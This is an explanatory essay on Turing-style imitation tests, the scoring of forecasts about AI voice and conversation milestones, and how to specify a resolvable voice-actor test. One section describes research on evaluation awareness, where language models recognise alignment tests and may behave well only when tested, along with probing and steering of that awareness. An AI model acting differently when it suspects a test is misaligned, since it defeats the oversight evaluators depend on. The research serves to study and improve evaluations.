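The proof depends on judges sampling from all possible conversations, and real judges don't. They made small talk in 61% of the games in the GPT-4.5 study, and a much smaller table could cover the most common small talk. The proof also rules out only pure memorisation, so a compact program could still use tricks that we wouldn't call intelligent, as ELIZA did. Shieber acknowledges that the reply defeats Block's argument but doesn't prove that passing is sufficient for intelligence. A different reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, without any need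 to appeal to its internal processes.

Shieber draws two lessons from the comparison with interactive proofs. A transcript is convincing only to the person who asked the questions, because outsiders can't know whether the judge stuck to topics that the system handles well. Developers' published conversations are therefore weaker evidence than a test with independent judges. Running two tests at once can also be worthless, because a six-line program could pass both by forwarding each judge's messages to the other. Organisers therefore need to make sure that no human is supplying the AI's answers.

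The dispute continues over current language models. A *Nature* comment from February 2026, reposted as Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, counts GPT-4.5's pass as part of the evidence that AI has reached human-level intelligence. In Communications of the ACM, Sarah Dillon of Cambridge University calls the test "irrelevant" because language models are "just sequence prediction machines". Her objection is psychologistic, like Block's, but it is incomplete because "sequence prediction" describes the task a model performs, not the processing it uses to perform it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus grants that the models arguably pass, but calls them "deeply flawed imitators". Tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems would do more to settle that disagreement than further imitation games.

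### Should evaluators stop comparing AI with people?

In August 2026 *Science* published *The next Turing tests*, a policy article by José Hernández-Orallo, Katherine Collins and colleagues. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary by a Cambridge research centre, explains that the article proposes to stop asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a person. Evaluators would instead consider three things:

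- **Diversity:** whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses for a particular role, instead of where it stands on a single ladder towards human-level AI.
- **Partnership:** whether working with AI supports people's thinking and creativity or makes them dependent and less skilled.
- **Systemicity:** whether a use of AI benefits society overall, including in the long term.

*From Imitation to Insight*, from King's E-Lab, reports that a 2025 conference on the same theme had reached a similar consensus, that Turing's test has become "a limiting metaphor" but is not dead.

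The criticism is strongest when people treat imitation as the goal of AI research. A developer who tries to copy a voice actor perfectly may overlook a tool that would help actors more. The criticism also applies to anyone who treats passing a single test as a step towards general human-level ability.

But whether AI can substitute for people is worth measuring even if substitution is a bad goal. A student deciding whether to train as a voice actor and a union negotiating a contract both need to know how likely it is that studios will be able to use AI instead of actors. A study of partnership might find that AI makes audiobook producers more creative but miss that they have stopped hiring narrators. Milestones for separate tasks also fit the article's idea of diversity, since each describes one ability in one role.

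### Matching the judge to the risk

For fraud, the relevant judge is an ordinary person who hasn't been warned. Barrington and colleagues' listeners, who were looking for AI voices, caught 61% of clones and had a d' of 0.73. Suppose the target of a phone scam can distinguish clones from real voices equally well but, like most people answering the phone, strongly expects a human caller. If that expectation puts the target's criterion c at 2, the target would catch only 5% of clones. A voice that clearly fails the voice-actor milestone could therefore work very well in a scam.

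Making the voice more realistic would then add little. If a criminal makes 10,000 calls, 95% of targets find the voice convincing, and 1% of those pay, the scam has 95 victims. A perfect voice would add five, while doubling the number of calls would add 95. Evaluators of fraud risk should therefore measure what each call costs and how often people hand over money or information, and compare the AI with a human caller. They could recruit volunteers who agree to receive test calls at unannounced times, and give them study money to use in the test. If the scam imitates a relative, the volunteers need to know the real person's voice.

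Tests with alert experts serve a different purpose, such as finding out whether a bank's investigators could later identify a recording as AI-generated. The Harvard Business School AI Institute argues that organisations need automated detection as well as vigilance, because software can outperform human judges.

### When the model is the judge

Developers test how AI models behave when given a chance to lie, cheat or cause harm. If a model can tell such a test from real use, it may behave well only when it is being tested. To find out whether the tests are realistic, researchers have to make the model the judge and have it try to tell tests from real use, instead of AI work from human work.

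*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that Needham and colleagues (2025) systematically investigated how models distinguish evaluation from deployment. It also describes work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 read transcripts and correctly identified tests of its alignment, often recognising their exact purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models recognise tests better, so realistic tests may get harder to build as models grow.

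Besides asking a model, researchers can examine its internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) did this with six open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair said the model was talking to a real user, and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in internal activity across the pairs to get a direction from "test" to "real use", then measured where new prompts fell along it. Half of the new prompts came from real conversations and half from a test of honesty.

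In every model, the area under the ROC curve was above 0.7 at the best layer (layers are the successive stages at which a model processes text). An area of 0.7 corresponds to a d' of about 0.74, or 70% accuracy in paired choice, so these tests were far from indistinguishable from real use. But choosing the best layer makes the result look somewhat stronger. Real conversations and honesty questions also differ in topic and style, which the measure may partly reflect. A stricter experiment would present the same task once as a test and once as a genuine request.

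In at least 93.9% of each model's 3,000 responses to the honesty test, GPT-5.4 found no sign that the model thought it was being tested. The internal measure barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. Evaluators who only read what a model writes could therefore miss that it has recognised a test.

Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said that it was being tested. But how often a model says this during tests doesn't show whether it can tell tests from real use, just as a hit rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. A model that suspects a test in every conversation will often say so, but its behaviour in tests may still be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere because it treats both alike. Evaluators therefore also need to measure how often the model says this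 in real use.

Evaluators also need to know whether a model that suspects it is being tested acts on that suspicion. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the internal activity of three models towards "test", the models more often mentioned that they were being tested. Evaluators could instead push a model towards "real use" and check whether it behaves worse. They would have to push moderately, because strong pushes made a fourth model return empty answers.

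## How to write a forecast question that resolves

The median respondent to AI Impacts' 2016 survey gave even odds that the voice-actor and Taylor Swift milestones would be feasible within ten years. Those ten years ended in the summer of 2026, and no published test shows whether AI had reached either milestone by then.

### Scoring the 2016 survey

Later surveys gave similar dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 results, put the song milestone 10.8 years away, based on 41 answers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which 38 researchers answered the voice-actor question, and their forecasts did not differ significantly from the 43 given in 2016. In 2023 Grace and colleagues collected about 250 estimates per task, and the combined forecast gave AI at least a 50% chance of producing the song by 2028. They kept every task from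 2016, even if they thought AI had already managed it, so respondents could give a future date for something that had already happened.

Levermore (2023) judged whether 32 of the 2016 tasks had been met by February 2023. He counted 10 as met, compared with about 9 implied by the survey's forecasts, and marked both the voice-actor and the Taylor Swift milestones as not met. Levermore called the judgements "somewhat subjective" and gave a 90% interval of 7 to 15 for the total. That range spans a quarter of the tasks, even though the uncertainty is only about what had already happened.

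The verdicts on the two milestones also affect the experts' accuracy score. Levermore used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. Under the scoring method, they had given each milestone a 10% chance, so each "false" verdict added 0.1², or 0.01, to the total, while a "true" would have added 0.9², or 0.81. Marking both true would have raised the average over the 32 tasks to about 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%.

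Much of the difficulty comes from the word "feasible", which includes tasks that a top lab could do within a year but has not tried. Levermore instead asked whether an AI had publicly done the task, which counts untried tasks as failures. For example, the median respondent had given a 90% chance that AI would beat the best humans at the game Angry Birds within six years, but nobody had shown that it could. A reader commenting on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* suggested that labs had probably not tried. Levermore agreed, and called this a weakness both of the analysis and "of the resolvability of the original survey". For the voice-actor milestone, companies are already working hard on synthetic voices, but a test with expert listeners is missing.

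Readers' comments also led Levermore to reverse two verdicts, on StarCraft and on explaining how a computer plays a game. The second verdict changed partly because ChatGPT had explained its moves well in a game of Scrabble.

The results table labels the voice-actor milestone "Read aloud better than humans". That describes quality rather than indistinguishability, and an AI could be indistinguishable from a mediocre actor without being better than humans. The label may not have influenced the verdict, since an appendix gave the full description.

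The form of the question can change a forecast. Survey respondents who were asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a Top 40 song gave a median answer of ten years. Others, who were asked for the probability within ten years, gave a median of 27.5%. Levermore found no such gap for the voice-actor milestone and a gap in the opposite direction for the Taylor Swift milestone. Forecasts from different surveys are therefore easier to compare if the question has the same form in each.

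### Questions tied to the Loebner Prize

Some question writers used an existing test instead of designing their own. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* describes the 2018 finals of the Loebner Prize contest. In each of four 25-minute rounds, each of four judges questioned one program and one person. A program that fooled half the judges would win the silver medal. The organisers held the contest once more in 2019, without judges, and then discontinued it. Shieber had argued in 1993 that the contest had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome.

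On Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts, five people answered *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*. Their combined estimate was July 2031, but Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous, presumably because the contest no longer existed. Another Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, attracted 791 forecasters, who put the chance at 60%. In December 2024 it was closed to new forecasts and awaiting resolution.

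Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four criteria, including that the AI can reliably pass a test equivalent to the one for the silver medal. Allowing an equivalent test means the question can still resolve if the contest ends, but someone has to decide which tests are equivalent. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the estimate moved from 2050 in early 2020 to January 2026 when the article was written. In October 2025 the question was still open, and the estimate was October 2027.

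The silver medal rule was also unreliable. If the four judges could only guess, a program would have a 50% chance of fooling each one, but only a 69% chance of fooling at least two. So a perfect imitator would miss the medal in almost a third of contests.

Later questions replaced the Loebner format with a longer and more adversarial test. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) requires conversations of at least two hours. The judges and human participants must all have an expert understanding of AI and its weaknesses, and try to make the AI fail. In October 2025 the question was open, with an estimated date of May 2029.

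The pass rule is much more lenient than the rest of the test, so an AI that experts usually recognise could pass. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five human participants, a judge counts against the AI only if they rank it below all five. Judges with a d' of about 1.15 would do that only half the time, even though they would correctly pick out the AI in 79% of pairings with a single human.

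Metaculus also has a question about general AI, which requires an AI to pass a two-hour adversarial test with text, images and audio, along with other tasks. The AI must be able to pass "reliably", but one demonstration is enough if the test is well designed. According to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, the question was open in March 2026, with an estimate of September 2032.

Stating a minimum test length can prevent arguments. Manifold's *AGI When?*, a question on a play-money prediction market, requires a test of at least two hours. When GPT-4.5's 73% result appeared, a trader pointed out that those games had lasted only five minutes, so the result could raise the forecast but not settle the question. Another trader noticed that the page gave an expected year of 2031 although 62% of the probability fell before 2030. The expected year was an average, which a few very late dates can make later,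 so a question about dates should specify whether it reports the average or the median.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor has bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) has stakes of $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

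Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges each chat by text with four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours per candidate. That makes 24 hours of interviews in one trial. The judges then label each candidate as human or machine and rank all four from least to most human. The computer has to pass on both counts:

- At least two of the three judges must label it human.
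- Its median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

A panel of three gives very noisy results. If a computer has a 30% chance of fooling each judge, independently of the others, the chance that it fools at least two is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

or about 22%. A session has at least three trials, but the rules don't set how many of them the computer must pass. The table shows how much this matters for the labelling requirement alone, assuming exactly three independent trials.

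| Chance of fooling each judge | Passes a single trial | Passes at least one of three | Passes at least two of three | Passes all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 52% | 12% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 50% | 13% |
| 70% | 78% | 99% | 88% | 48% |

The ranking also adds noise. If the judges could not tell the computer from the people and ranked them at random, the computer would meet the ranking requirement in only 56% of trials. A perfect imitator would therefore have at most an 18% chance of passing all three trials. If one pass were enough, a computer that judges usually recognise could win the bet for Kurzweil by luck.

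The bet's rules settle disagreements better than they account for chance. A committee of Kurzweil, Kapor and a third member chosen by both sets the detailed procedure. If the two can't agree on the third member, the Long Now Foundation appoints someone with a middle position. The general rules can change only if they prove inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intent. Whoever calls for an early session has to fund it, and the foundation need not hold more than two early sessions. The rules don't specify who pays for the final session in 2029. If no computer has passed by the end of that year, Kapor wins.

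The committee also chooses the judges, using its "best judgment", and this choice could decide the bet. Kapor argues that a computer without human experiences cannot fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it". But the rules don't require judges to know about AI or to try to expose the computer. The rules also exclude people whose intelligence has been enhanced by machine intelligence, including through an external computer. This requirement was easy to satisfy in 2002, but the committee may now have to decide whether someone who uses a chatbot every day still qualifies.

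Claims that an AI has passed a Turing test elsewhere don't affect the bet. In 2014, supporters of the chatbot Eugene Goostman announced that it had passed, but Kurzweil disagreed and predicted a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). In June 2026, Rao's *AI has passed the Turing test* reported that two language models had convinced people they were human, but a news report can't replace a session under the bet's rules.

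Forecasters disagree widely about who will win. Metaculus's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) stood at 85% for Kurzweil in October 2025. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% that July, and Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed two related markets at 52% and 55% in November. The sites have different users, which may explain part of the gap. Doubt that the final session will take place may also lower the 60% figure, because that market pays out only if the Long Now Foundation announces a winner.

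### Ways to settle a question

Forecasters often grade their own predictions. Toews had forecast that an AI system would pass a "Turing test for speech" during 2025. In *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*, published at year's end, Toews (2025) marked the forecast wrong because voice models still responded with a lag, struggled with interruptions and sounded too polished. Traders on Manifold's *An AI system will pass the Turing test for speech* had agreed to accept Toews's decision, and the market resolved No.

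The verdict was probably right, because conversational speech systems rarely passed for human in the study by Li and colleagues. But in a closer case, two careful people could talk to the same system and disagree, so the traders would have been forecasting Toews's opinion.

More specific wording helps only if it covers every part that matters. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* reviews a prediction that AI could "regularly" fool a randomly chosen, non-expert American judge in a ten-minute test. The prediction specifies the judge and the length of the test, but "regularly" could mean 30% of the time or 70%. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes scoring forecasts with a lot of help from AI models. A model could search for studies that meet a question's criteria, but it can't provide the results of a listening test that nobody has run.

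Question writers who don't want to rely on their own verdict have three main options:

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned test | The test matches the question exactly | Somebody has to pay for it and run it |
| First qualifying published study | Costs the question writer almost nothing | There may be no such study, or the first may be a fluke |
| Resolution council, a panel of experts who vote | Can decide whether a task was "feasible" even if no lab tried it | Forecasters have to predict the members' opinions |

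The best way to resolve a question about an indistinguishability milestone is to commission a test, because published studies rarely use the judges and materials that the question specifies. A council is more useful for settling minor disputes, such as whether a test is still valid if three judges drop out. It could also apply the survey's definition of "feasible", but its members would have to imagine what recordings a lab might have made and how experts would have reacted to them.

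If nobody runs a test, the question can either resolve as No or be annulled, meaning that no forecast is scored. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI will be good enough by the deadline and, independently, a 40% chance that somebody will test it. If an untested AI counts as No, the correct forecast is only 28%, which a reader could mistake for pessimism about AI. Annulment avoids this problem, so it is usually the better default for a question about what AI can do. The forecast then applies only to cases where someone runs a test. In practice, people are more likely to run one when AI seems ready, so the forecast may be somewhat higher than 70%.

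A neutral funder, such as a foundation or the forecasting site, should set aside the money for the test before the question opens. This makes the question much less likely to be annulled. If a developer contributes, the organiser should still choose the judges and own the data.

**If studies conflict.** The criteria should require all qualifying studies of the same AI to be combined. If a question resolves Yes on the first study to report a pass, failures before and after it don't count. Suppose experts are right in 520 of 1,000 independent judgements in one study, and in 348 of 600 in another study of the same AI. The first study's 90% interval is 49.4% to 54.6%, which is within a five-point margin of 50%. Combined, the two studies give 54.3%, with an interval of 52.2% to 56.3%, which extends beyond that margin. These two studies differ by more than chance would usually produce, so a council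 should also check whether they used different kinds of passage or judge. A study in which another AI failed doesn't conflict with a pass, because the milestone needs only one AI that can do the task.

### The voice-actor milestone as a full specification

The question below asks whether experts can tell an AI narrator from professional actors by the end of 2028. It fills in all six parts of a specification and adds the rules a forecast needs. Another question writer could reasonably change many of the numbers, but forecasters need to know them before they start.

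| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Measure | The share of pairs in which judges correctly say which recording is AI |
| Passages | 120 unpublished English passages of about 150 words, which take roughly a minute to read; half are fiction with dialogue, including characters who shout, whisper or cry |
| Human comparison | 120 actors with at least five years of paid voice work, each of whom reads one passage for a normal fee |
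| AI recordings | One AI system reads every passage, in a different voice each time; each voice matches the actor's gender, accent and approximate age but does not copy any actor in the test |
| Selection and editing | Three takes per passage from each side; the same producer picks the best and applies the same loudness and noise reduction to both; no other editing |
| Sample size | 120 judges assess 20 pairs each, which gives 2,400 judgements, 20 for every pair |
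| Judges | People with at least five years of paid work directing, casting or editing voice recordings, drawn at random from those who apply; the average of the whole group decides |
| Incentive | $100 an hour, plus $5 for every correct answer |
| Freedom to probe | Up to five minutes per pair on a supervised computer; judges may replay, slow down and view plots of the sound, but may not use AI detectors, watermark readers or file metadata |
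| Positive controls | Four more pairs per judge: two with an obviously synthetic voice and two with one that experts identified about 60% of the time in a pilot |
| Valid test | Judges are right about at least 90% of the obvious controls and significantly more than half of the subtle ones |
| Rule for the verdict | Yes if the whole 90% confidence interval for average accuracy lies between 45% and 55%; No if a valid test gives any other result |
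| AI system | The organiser names it before recruiting judges, and the developer submits a final version, with all its instructions, by 30 June 2028 |
| Deadline | The organiser publishes the result by 31 December 2028 |
| If there is no valid test | The organiser repeats an invalid test once with new judges; if there is still no valid result by the deadline, combined published studies that meet every other line decide, and otherwise the question is annulled |
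| Disputes | Three people, named when the question opens, decide by majority and publish their reasons |

The sample size allows for differences between judges and between pairs. If judges' long-run scores have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, and pairs vary in difficulty with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the average is about

√(0.11²/120 + 0.10²/120 + 0.228/2,400) = 0.017

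where 0.228 is the variance that remains in each answer. To pass, the AI would need judges to get between about 1,146 and 1,254 of the 2,400 pairs right, or roughly 48% to 52%. An AI that experts truly could not distinguish would do so about 82% of the time. One that they could identify in 55% of pairs would pass about 5% of the time.

The fees would come to about $50,000 if each actor received $150. That includes $24,000 for the judges' time, about $8,000 for their bonuses and $18,000 for the actors. Recruitment, studio time and analysis could easily double the total.

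Requiring the AI to invent its voices makes a Yes harder to get, because listeners have found invented voices easier to detect than clones. The 45% limit also makes a Yes harder, because the AI would fail if experts consistently took it for the human. A question writer could drop this limit. Using the judges' average makes a Yes easier, because one exceptional editor could not block it.

The specification also drops the word "feasible". If a lab had the ability in early 2028 but released nothing by June, the question would still resolve on the system the organiser tested. This makes the question slightly narrower than the survey's, but people on both sides can check the answer.

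### What the published evidence would settle

None of the published speech studies would resolve this question as Yes. In the closest, by Varadhan and colleagues, two commercial systems matched professional actors, but the study used only two actors and no expert listeners.

The same studies would not resolve the question as No either. Several systems clearly failed with ordinary listeners, but most were open-source models that the best commercial systems already outperformed. The poor results in spoken conversation depend partly on timing and interruptions, which don't arise when an AI reads a passage aloud.

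The match with two actors is still a good reason to expect that AI could pass with ordinary listeners on short clips. It is much weaker evidence about editors who can replay a minute of dialogue and look at the waveform. A forecast for the full specification should therefore be lower than one for a test with the public, although newer systems may have closed some of the gap.

### A cheaper version

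A smaller test could have 30 experts each judge 20 pairs online in about an hour. It would need 40 actors, each reading one passage for 30 seconds, and the fees would be about $11,000. The AI would pass if the whole 90% interval lay between 40% and 60%. An AI that experts could not distinguish from a human would pass about 86% of the time.

The wider margin weakens the test most. An AI that experts identify in 55% of pairs would pass this version 46% of the time, compared with 5% for the full one. Judges would also hear half as much of each performance, so they would often miss a flaw that appears about once a minute. The organiser could not be sure that judges working at home had not used AI detectors. The test could still include the obvious control, but it would have too few judges to check reliably whether they noticed the subtle one.

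The question's title should state these limits, for example "Will experts be right at most 60% of the time about 30-second AI narrations?" Readers would then be unlikely to mistake a Yes for a Yes to the original milestone. Replacing the experts with members of the public would save little more money, since the judges' time costs only about $3,000, and the test would no longer include the "expert listener" that the milestone requires.
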